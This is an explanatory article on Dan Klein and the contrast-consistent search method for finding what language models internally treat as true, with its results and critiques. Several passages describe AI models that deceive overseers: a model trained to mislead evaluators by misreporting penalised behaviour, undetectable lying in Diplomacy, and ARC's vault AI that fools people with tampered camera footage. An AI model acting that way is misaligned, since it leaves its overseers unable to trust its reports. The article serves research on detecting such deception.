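# Dan Klein and the search for what language models know

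## What problem did Klein and his co-authors take up, and how does their method work?

Dan Klein is a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. CITRIS's *Daniel Klein*, a University of California profile, lists degrees from Cornell, Oxford and Stanford, and the Grace Murray Hopper Award for young computer scientists. Klein took leave from Berkeley to help found Semantic Machines, which built software for natural conversation with computers, according to General Catalyst's *A Tale of Faith in a Founder*, an account by one of the company's investors. Microsoft bought the company in May 2018 (Microsoft, 2018). When Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Klein in April 2026 in *Why LLMs Are Plausibility Engines, Not Truth Engines*, he was both a professor and chief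 technology officer of another start-up, Scaled Cognition.

In AI safety, Klein is associated mainly with one paper, which appeared in 2022 and went to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* proposed a way to find out whether a language model treats a statement as true by examining the model's internal computations and ignoring its answers. Its authors are, in order, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, and Burns marks the first two as equal contributors. Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley advised by Klein and Steinhardt, later defended the work in an essay and an interview. The opinions in both are Burns's own, and Klein did not put his name to them.

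Klein had worked on learning without labelled answers before. In *Unsupervised Learning for Natural Language Processing*, he presented three systems that learned this way. One built a translation dictionary from texts in two languages that were not translations of each other, using structure the texts had in common. The 2022 paper also uses structure in place of labels, specifically the logical relation between a statement and its negation.

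### Why a model's answers can be wrong even when it has the information

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. When people commonly get something wrong, the best prediction of what they would write is the wrong answer, so a model that imitates them well will repeat it. Developers usually add a second stage of training that makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people rate highly. This helps with errors that raters notice, but they won't lower a rating for an error they can't detect. If such an error makes the answer more appealing, training will encourage it.

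Burns and colleagues describe both kinds of training as potentially "misaligned with the truth". They expect the problem to grow as models take on work that people find hard to check. In their discussion, they also suggest that a model might gain an incentive to mislead evaluators, because it would earn a higher reward by misreporting bad behaviour that they would penalise. They give the example of the board game Diplomacy, in which players benefit from lying to one another. A program trained to win at it might learn to lie in ways that no opponent can detect, while still representing internally that it is lying.

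Collecting more correct answers does not obviously help, because people have to supply them, and the hard cases are those in which people do not know the answer. Klein and his co-authors therefore required their method to use neither correct answers nor the model's own outputs, since the accuracy of those outputs is in doubt. That leaves latent knowledge, which is information a model holds internally, whether or not it appears in the output.

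### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Klein and his co-authors took up a problem already known as eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had set it out under that title for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, using a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering. The problem is how to extract that information from it.

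Christiano and colleagues argue that an add-on, the "reporter", trained on questions that people can answer with confidence may not answer other questions honestly, because two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training data cannot separate them. They differ in the case of the doctored camera, where the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Human mistakes in the training data make the problem worse, because the simulator copies them and so fits the data better.

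ARC works on this as a contest between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a coherent scenario in which it fails. One such scenario is enough to reject the strategy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this strict test is needed because a technique that works on human-level systems could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. ARC reported that it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of, so by that standard the problem was open.

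Klein and his co-authors describe ELK (the usual abbreviation) as a worst-case theoretical problem, and their own version of it as an empirical problem on which existing models allow progress. High average accuracy over many datasets supports the empirical project, but it would not count in ARC's contest, where a breaker need only describe one possible model on which the method fails. Such a description does not show that the method fails on any existing model. The empirical work has continued without Klein. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, reports a label-free algorithm that competes with training on human labels in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions.

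### Activations and probes

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for each word or word fragment. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from these activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text lies. Researchers normally train a probe with supervision, by giving it texts with the correct answers and adjusting the weights until it reproduces those answers. An unsupervised probe is trained without the correct answers, so it needs some other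 training goal.

Burns, speaking for himself, has offered a reason to expect truth to show up in a model's activations. After a run of accurate sentences, the next one is likely to be accurate too, so keeping track of accuracy would help a model predict text. This makes an internal record of truth plausible, but it does not establish that one exists, much less that a single direction captures it. The paper treats both as hypotheses to test.

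### Contrast-consistent search

The method, called contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a set of questions without answers. Klein and his co-authors turn each question into a contrast pair by writing it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", as in "Is 2+2=4? Yes" and "Is 2+2=4? No". For film reviews, the two versions end in "positive" and "negative". For news articles with several possible topics, they pair the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one and shuffle the order. The rest of the method depends on exactly one half of each pair being true.

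The model then processes each half separately, and the authors record the activations at the last token (the last word or fragment) in a chosen layer. Some of their models have an encoder, which reads text, and a decoder, which writes it. To use the encoder's activations, they have to give it the proposed answer along with the question. Otherwise it would receive the same text twice and produce the same activations.

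At this point the two groups of activations differ in an unhelpful way: every text in one group ends in "Yes" and every text in the other ends in "No". A probe could pick up on that word and nothing else, assigning probability 1 to the whole first group and 0 to the whole second. Its answers would be confident and perfectly consistent, and they would contain no information about the questions. To prevent this, the authors compute the mean of the "Yes" activations and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the "No" group with its own mean. Both groups now average zero, so a linear probe's raw score has the same average in each. (They also rescale the numbers, a step they consider less essential.)

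The subtraction works only if the right answers are a reasonable mix of "Yes" and "No". If they were all "Yes", the difference between true and false would coincide with the difference between "Yes" and "No", and subtracting the means would remove both.

Next comes the probe itself. For a centred activation vector *a* it computes

p = σ(θ·a + b)

where θ is the list of weights, b is a single adjustable number, and σ is the sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The authors interpret the result as the probability that the text is true. Write p(Yes) for the probability the probe gives to the half that ends in "Yes", and p(No) for the half that ends in "No".

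Training adjusts θ and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each pair the loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(Yes), p(No))]²

The consistency loss is based on the logic of negation. If one half of a pair is true with probability 0.7, the other should be true with probability 0.3, and the loss is zero exactly when the two add up to one. A probe could satisfy this term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, so the method adds a confidence loss. EleutherAI, a research group that later built on the method, gives the same reason for the second term. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, so minimizing it pushes at least one of the two towards zero. A probe could satisfy the confidence loss alone by answering 0 to everything, but the consistency loss rules this out because two zeros do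 not add up to one.

Suppose the probe gives p(Yes) = 0.9 and p(No) = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. To get a single answer, the method averages p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), which are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". The average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, so the method answers "Yes". The table compares this case with some others.

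| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total loss | Averaged probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0.25 per pair. The lowest loss a constant answer can reach is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, by always answering 0.4. To get well below that, the probe must use something in the activations that differs between the two halves of a pair.

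The search starts from a random direction and makes 1,000 passes through the data. The authors repeat it ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss. They don't need the correct answers for this step either. EleutherAI found that the quality of the probe can vary greatly between runs, datasets and models, and that finding a good one may take many attempts.

Neither term measures truth. The loss describes a property that flips between a statement and its negation, and Klein and his co-authors were counting on few properties in a model's activations behaving that way. Their probes were slightly more accurate on average at answering questions than the models' own outputs, but critics later proved that other features can satisfy the same loss.

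### Which group is the true one?

The last two rows of the table have the same loss and opposite answers. In one, the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" half and 0.1 to the "No" half, and in the other it does the reverse. More generally, if a probe's probabilities add up to one within each pair, replacing every probability by one minus itself swaps the two numbers in each pair and leaves both loss terms unchanged. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. A probe that gives high numbers to true statements has the same loss as one that gives high numbers to false statements, and the random starting point can decide which one the search finds.

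In their evaluation, the authors scored the probe under both labellings and reported the better score. Choosing the better score uses a small amount of information from the correct answers. A probe that agreed with the correct answers 30 per cent of the time would count as 70 per cent accurate, and no probe could score below 50. On 400 test questions, about the number the authors held out from most datasets, coin-flipping would average roughly 52 per cent under this rule. That gain is too small to explain a high accuracy, but someone using CCS on questions to which nobody knows the answers could not apply the rule.

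In an appendix, Klein and his co-authors propose a way to tell which group is the true one without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "2+2=4" and "2+2=5" in different groups. If the grouping separates true statements from false ones, one of the two is false, so their conjunction, "2+2=4 and 2+2=5", must also be false. Whichever group the probe assigns the conjunction to is therefore the false group. The disjunction, "2+2=4 or 2+2=5", must be true and provides a second check.

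Klein and his co-authors present this as possible in principle, and the appendix contains no experiment with it. The test requires the model to handle "and" and "or" correctly and the probe to carry over from simple statements to compound ones. Even if both held, the test would only show which of the probe's two answers means "true", and only if the probe had already found truth or something very like it. A probe that had found what a well-informed person would believe would also pass, because those beliefs obey the same rules for "and" and "or".

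### When the method can work

Klein and his co-authors say that CCS requires the model's activations to contain a direction that separates true inputs from false ones well enough for a supervised probe, which has access to the correct answers, to reach high accuracy. For this to happen, the model must be able to evaluate whether a statement is true, and it must actually do so while processing the text.

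The second condition is easy to overlook. A model might be able to check a long multiplication when asked, but not check it when the multiplication merely appears in a passage it is reading. Its activations would then contain no information about whether the result was right, so no probe could recover that information, however good the training method. When CCS fails on some class of questions, the model may therefore have lacked the knowledge, or had it and not used it. Klein and his co-authors acknowledge that they do not know precisely when the two conditions hold.

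## How well did the method work, and what produced the result?

Klein and his co-authors tested CCS in 2022 on six language models published between 2019 and 2021, which are small by current standards. For example, GPT-J has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and UnifiedQA, which was trained specifically to answer questions, has 11 billion.

The questions came from ten standard datasets. Some asked whether a film or product review was positive. Others asked what topic a text was about, which ending suited a story, or whether one sentence followed from another. The authors took 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained the probe on 60 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. They put each question in about nine wordings, or prompts, and balanced the labels so that each of the two answers was correct half the time.

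They compared CCS with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gives the correct answer the higher probability. They also calibrated the outputs by shifting the cut-off until each answer came up half the time, because models often favour one answer word whatever the question. A probe trained with the correct answers gave the supervised ceiling.

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) |
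|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| **Mean of these five** | **62.8** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

On average, CCS beat the calibrated outputs by 4 points, about a quarter of the distance to the supervised ceiling. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated outputs. The reported sampling error was at most 0.8 points, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the lead.

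The choice of models matters more. CCS gained 12.7 points on T5 but averaged a gain of under 2 on the other four models. On RoBERTa, it did 2 points worse than the calibrated outputs. On GPT-J, it did better than the calibrated outputs, but its score of 61.7 is not far above the 52 or so that coin-flipping would score when the better of the two labellings counts. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated why CCS does poorly on autoregressive models such as GPT-J, which only predict the next token, and reported some improvement. They also used conjunctions to work out which group is true, an idea the 2022 paper had left untested.

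The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. This training made T0's outputs unusually accurate, and CCS was 13 points less accurate than they were. Excluding T0 is defensible, but it helps CCS. With T0 included, its average lead over the models' outputs shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.2. The supervised probe reached 90.5 per cent on T0, so T0's activations contained the information and CCS missed a good part of it.

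### Misleading prompts

Klein and his co-authors mainly wanted to recover the right answer when a model's output is wrong, so they tried to make the outputs wrong. They put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt (for instance, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon), hoping the model would imitate them. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8.

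This is the paper's most direct evidence for latent knowledge, and it comes from one model out of six. The prefix changed the other five models' calibrated accuracy by less than 4 points, and raised it in two of them. Models that the prompts did not mislead can't be used to test whether a method withstands misleading prompts. On DeBERTa, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS by 3.1 points and that of the model's outputs by only 0.8.

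It is also unclear why the prefix affected UnifiedQA. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the strange format, rather than the falsehoods, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. They also looked at which words UnifiedQA gave the highest probability after a film review. The top words were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but many were numbers with it, like several of the answers in the prefix. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix, but it fits at least as well with the prefix distracting the model. They did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

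CCS did worse in a later test on Google's Gemma 3. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that 70 of 100 CCS runs produced a probe at least 90 per cent accurate on held-out factual questions. After a conversation, those probes often scored below chance, even on generic factual questions.

### Transfer and the middle layers

A probe could score well by learning some quirk of one dataset. To check for this, Klein and his co-authors trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, slightly more than the 71.2 per cent from training on each dataset separately. What the probe learned from reviews was evidently useful for other kinds of question too. However, they recentred the activations for each new dataset, so the probe needed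 a batch of unlabelled questions from a new task before it could be used on that task.

In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better in the middle layers than in the last layer, just before the output. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that CCS merely recovers the answer the model is about to give, because it should then work best in the last layer. The results with the misleading prefix were similar. CCS's accuracy held up with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder but fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent with activations from its decoder, nearly as large a drop as in the model's outputs.

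The researchers also tested CCS where the model's outputs should be of little use. They took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gave it product reviews with no words missing, and moved the answer word from the end of the prompt to the middle. CCS still reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, against 71.6 per cent for a method based on the outputs. This is strong evidence that CCS can find information the outputs don't express well, though it comes from one model and one easy task.

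### What the contrast pairs contribute

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss function that penalizes uncertain or inconsistent probabilities. The 2022 paper also reports results for simpler methods on the same pairs, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the pairs from that of the loss function.

The simplest uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For each question, the authors subtracted the centred "No" activations from the centred "Yes" activations. They then found the direction in which these differences varied most, and sorted the questions by which side of zero they fell on. This scored 70.1 per cent. Another method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, scored 70.2. (In the paper's first version, Burns and colleagues gave 69.2 and 69.8.)

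Neither method uses the CCS loss, yet both keep about three quarters of the 4-point lead over the calibrated outputs. The loss function adds roughly one point. Most of the lead comes from the pairing. The two halves of a pair are the same text apart from the answer, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, such as topic, length and style. Centring also removes the average effect of the answer word, so one of the main remaining differences between pairs is whether the answer is right.

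PCA also comes closer to the CCS loss than it appears to. Let *x* and *y* be the scores that some direction gives to the "Yes" half and the "No" half of a pair. Centring makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the total when *x* and *y* have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Suppose every score is either +1 or −1. If the two halves always get opposite scores, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If they always get the same score, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A search for the largest variance is therefore already a search for confident, consistent answers. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit this breakdown to Nora Belrose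 and colleagues.

Their own experiments, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, show when the two methods give different results. When they took activations at the answer word, PCA matched CCS to within a point on the five datasets where CCS was most reliable. When they took them at the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to between 51 and 56 per cent on three datasets where CCS typically scored 92 to 99. In each case, one of the next few directions in order of variance did separate true from false, but the first direction, which PCA used, captured something else that varied more.

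Schouten and Bloem also removed each half of the CCS loss in turn. Average accuracy on the five datasets stayed between 81 and 100 per cent with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60 and 70 per cent with only the consistency term. So the consistency term, which is based on the logic of negation and gave the method its name, contributed less than the confidence term. The confidence term is there to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but they found that it also pushes the probe towards directions of high variance, much as PCA does.

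A high-variance direction helps only if it is related to truth. COPA, which was also among the ten datasets used in 2022, consists of questions about causes and effects. On COPA, the direction with the strongest contrast tracked whether the proposed answer was pleasant or unpleasant, and CCS did little better than chance.

### Random probes and rival directions

If truth is so prominent in the activations, a probe might find it with little searching. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested this on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. Roger used a modified version of the CCS code and warned that the original had major bugs. One CCS probe trained on all these datasets together did about as well as probes trained on each dataset separately, which supports the original paper's claim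 that CCS finds something the tasks have in common.

Roger then tested untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some of the easy datasets. Burns, speaking for himself, replied in the comments that going from 75 to 95 per cent cuts the errors fivefold, and that the success of random probes is further evidence of how prominent the true-false distinction is. He doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, but accepted that future work should compare its results with random probes rather than with coin-flipping. The 2022 paper has no such comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the 71.2 per cent average came from training the probe.

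Roger next asked whether CCS finds the only direction for truth or one of many. Roger trained a probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. Accuracy had dropped only slightly by the twentieth probe. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92 per cent with the first probe to 91 per cent with the second. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features, and that it might be hard to work out which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

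Burns answered that he and his co-authors had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He cared more about whether the twenty probes give different answers, and he suspected that they mostly don't. For example, if every true statement were at the point (1, 1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, −1), each of the three coordinates would sort the statements perfectly. The coordinates are at right angles to one another, but they would all give the same answers. Roger had also found that removing one direction, the line from the average false statement to the average true one, brought accuracy down to about 50 per cent. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one feature.

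Burns is probably right about these datasets, because two probes that are 92 and 91 per cent accurate can disagree on at most 17 per cent of two-answer questions. But that limit depends on knowing the correct answers. The method is meant for questions that people can't answer. On those, the probes could disagree far more often, and neither Roger nor Burns had measured how often they do.

Roger's finding about the loss is harder to answer. On questions outside the training set, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. They often scored both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Their answers still tended to be right because they usually gave the correct half a higher probability. The probes had overfitted, adapting to accidental patterns in the training questions. This happens easily when a probe has over a thousand weights and at most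 600 training questions per dataset.

The paper's opening figure obscured this, because it showed well-separated probabilities with no note that they came from the training questions. Burns agreed that this was an omission and said the authors were correcting it. He otherwise thought the point secondary, because CCS needs no labels, so users can always include the questions they care about in the training set, and because he cared more about accuracy than about loss. This is a fair defence of using CCS to sort statements into two groups. It is a weaker defence of treating the probe's outputs as probabilities of truth, since the two probabilities for a new question may not add up to even roughly one.

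Roger's last experiment may help explain the poor results with GPT-J. Adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate in GPT-J's last layer, though a supervised probe still did well there. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger suggested that information about truth may be easier to find in earlier layers, because the last layer of such a model mainly serves to predict the next word. Burns noted that this resembled his own result with middle layers. The 2022 paper used the last layer by default, so it may have understated how well CCS can work on GPT-J.

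### Unbalanced labels

All the 2022 results come from datasets in which the two answers were equally common. Balancing a dataset this way requires the correct answers, which a user of CCS would not have. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) found that accuracy on film reviews fell as they made the labels less balanced. The decline was milder on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

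Subtracting the group means causes this. Suppose a direction gives true statements a score of +1 and false ones −1, and "Yes" is correct for 90 per cent of the questions. The "Yes" halves then average 0.8 and the "No" halves −0.8. After subtraction, the two halves of a question whose answer is "Yes" score 0.2 and −0.2 instead of 1 and −1. For these questions, nine out of every ten, the gap between the halves shrinks from 2 to 0.4, so a little noise is enough to reverse the answer.

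By this reasoning, it should make no difference which answer dominates. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found that it does. They trained CCS and PCA probes on solutions to school mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B, and varied the share of solutions that were correct. When all the training solutions were correct, both methods did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When all were incorrect, both did as well as with the balanced set or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and the arithmetic above does not explain it.

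They also tried to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from harmless ones, a task closer to what safety researchers might want. Most real examples would be harmless, so they trained on sets that were 99 or 100 per cent harmless. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen harmless sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. No method that learned from these sets got above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but 0.67 on the smaller model.

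## Does the method find knowledge or some other feature?

CCS assumes that few features behave like truth under negation. In a December 2022 essay giving his own views, Burns proposed a plan based on this assumption.

Burns accepted that a search for truth could find other features instead, such as what a human would call true. He guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only what a human would say, and he wrote that the paper did not show how to tell a model's beliefs from human opinion. His plan was for later models that know things people don't. He expected such a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. It would often help the model to track whether a claim is true or whether people would accept it, but rarely whether Bill Gates would. Researchers could therefore list the candidates by repeating a search like CCS, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated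 with the ones they already had. Choosing from the list would take little extra information, since one bit is enough for two candidates and ten bits are enough for 1,024.

Burns proposed getting that information from questions too hard for any human. On these, the probability for "what a human would say" should hover around 50 per cent, while the probability for the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 100. This works only if people realise they don't know the answers. A commenter on the essay objected that people can be confident because someone has deceived them, as in ARC's story of the doctored camera.

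Another commenter thought the list could be enormous. Suppose a model stores each of *d* facts on its own axis, at +1 if a text states the fact and −1 if the text denies it. Any choice of +1 or −1 for each axis defines a direction that gives every statement and its denial opposite scores. There are 2^*d* such directions, more than a thousand for ten facts, and only one gives +1 to all the true statements. The commenter doubted that real models store facts so neatly, but expected them to group facts by who accepts them, such as members of one political party but not another, which would still allow many combinations.

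### Any yes/no property can satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, proved a more general result. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. A probe that outputs *h* for the "Yes" half of each pair and 1 − *h* for the "No" half has a CCS loss of zero, and its answers repeat *h*. In the table, *h* is 1 if the question begins with "Is" and 0 if it begins with "Are".

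| Question | Correct answer | *h* | p(Yes) | p(No) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 2+2=4? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe has a perfect loss and gets half the questions right, as a coin would.

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any trained probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a new probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss. Wherever the two sortings disagree, the new probe replaces each of the trained probe's two probabilities, p, with 1 − p. The theorem requires the loss to treat high and low probabilities symmetrically, which the original loss did not quite do.

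Both theorems concern probes that exist in theory. Training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to produce their outputs. For the example in the table, the activations would need a direction that combines the question's first word with the answer after it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their proofs show that a low loss isn't a sign of truth, but they don't predict what CCS will find in a real model. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments because that depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

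### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used three models, the largest being the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and trained probes from 50 random starting points in each setting. With ordinary prompts, CCS and simpler unsupervised methods sorted film reviews well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. PCA now sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

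This is puzzling because both halves of a pair end in the same added word. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer the explanation that models may also represent combinations of features. For example, one direction could give +1 to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and −1 to the other two combinations. The two halves of every pair would then have opposite scores. Subtracting the group means would change nothing, because half the texts in each group would score +1 and half −1, so each mean would already be zero. The direction would satisfy the CCS loss and sort the questions by the added word.

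A real dataset is unlikely to contain anything so odd, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted an opinion. In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and randomly assigned her the view that the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. They may have detected a simulated person's beliefs or, as a footnote in the paper suggests, only whether two words matched, since the prompt contains Alice's "positive" or "negative" and then the proposed answer.

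The next experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states her view of the text. The task was to identify a text's topic. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate. This experiment comes closest of them all to the human simulator that ARC worried about, but its result is also the least secure. Laurito and colleagues tried to repeat the result on three other models, but CCS stayed accurate.

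Farquhar and colleagues also varied the wording of prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy improved when they told Chinchilla to take each question literally, whether or not the prompt also had a fictional Professor Smith answer. They argue that a probe that detected knowledge would not depend on such details. A similar test by Laurito and colleagues makes it less likely that the instruction helped by making the model better at judging what is true. On Mistral 7B, CCS scored 66 per cent with a plain prompt, 73 with the literal instruction and 76 with the professor. A supervised probe scored 81 with all three, so the information was equally available each time, and the wording changed only how easily CCS could find it.

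Burns's plan depends on truth-like features being few. Farquhar and colleagues disagree that they will be, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Burns's claim was narrower, since he allowed that a prompt could introduce a particular person's view, as the prompts in every Alice experiment did. The experiments therefore don't refute his claim, but they do show limits to his method's usefulness, because ordinary conversations with a model are full of people's opinions, including the user's.

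### Negation and common belief

CCS can also go wrong without a planted distraction. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the layers they report, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The probes had mostly detected negation. In one layer, they gave plain sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although only about half the plain sentences were true.

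Subtracting each group's mean should stop a linear probe from separating the two groups, but the reported figures come from a small neural network, which can still separate them. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results from the other versions they tried, so the use of a neural network may not be the whole explanation.

Their supervised probes had trouble with negation too. After training on labelled statements about other subjects, these probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated ones, worse than guessing. With more training data, including negated statements about companies, they reached 53 to 60 per cent on the negated facts. Even a probe trained on correct labels may not have found truth, because many other properties can match the labels on a limited set of examples.

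Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency could never single out truth. In their example, the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed also adds up to one with the probability that it is false or not commonly believed. This example is weaker than it looks, because the probe would have to check for one property in the plain sentence and a different one in its negation. If it checked for "true and commonly believed" in both, it would answer 0 twice for a true claim that most people reject, and the consistency loss would be 1. The property "most people believe this" is a stronger counterexample, because wherever most people have an opinion, they accept one of the two sentences and reject the other.

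Even an accurate probe might not be detecting beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes good predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but these predictions are not what the uncle believes. They argue that a pattern in the activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it, and that low loss and high accuracy can't establish that it does. They consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

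### Models that are wrong when Bob is present

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) gives better evidence that models can hold correct information while giving wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

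The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a case where people can check only easy answers and the model's output on the hard ones is wrong. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 per cent matches a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 100 per cent matches one trained with correct answers on Alice's questions. They also trained the unsupervised methods on all the questions, as the methods' inventors intended.

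| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, using contrast pairs | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

The supervised result is encouraging for the wider project, because the probe recovered most of the truth on questions harder than any it had trained on, in models trained to answer them wrongly. The CCS result is less encouraging, because CCS got much worse with the addition of questions that people couldn't label, the kind an unsupervised method is meant for. CCS also got worse when Mallen and colleagues varied the wording. With ten or more phrasings mixed on Mistral 7B, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions dropped from 67 per cent to about zero, while the supervised probe dropped only from 87 to 83.

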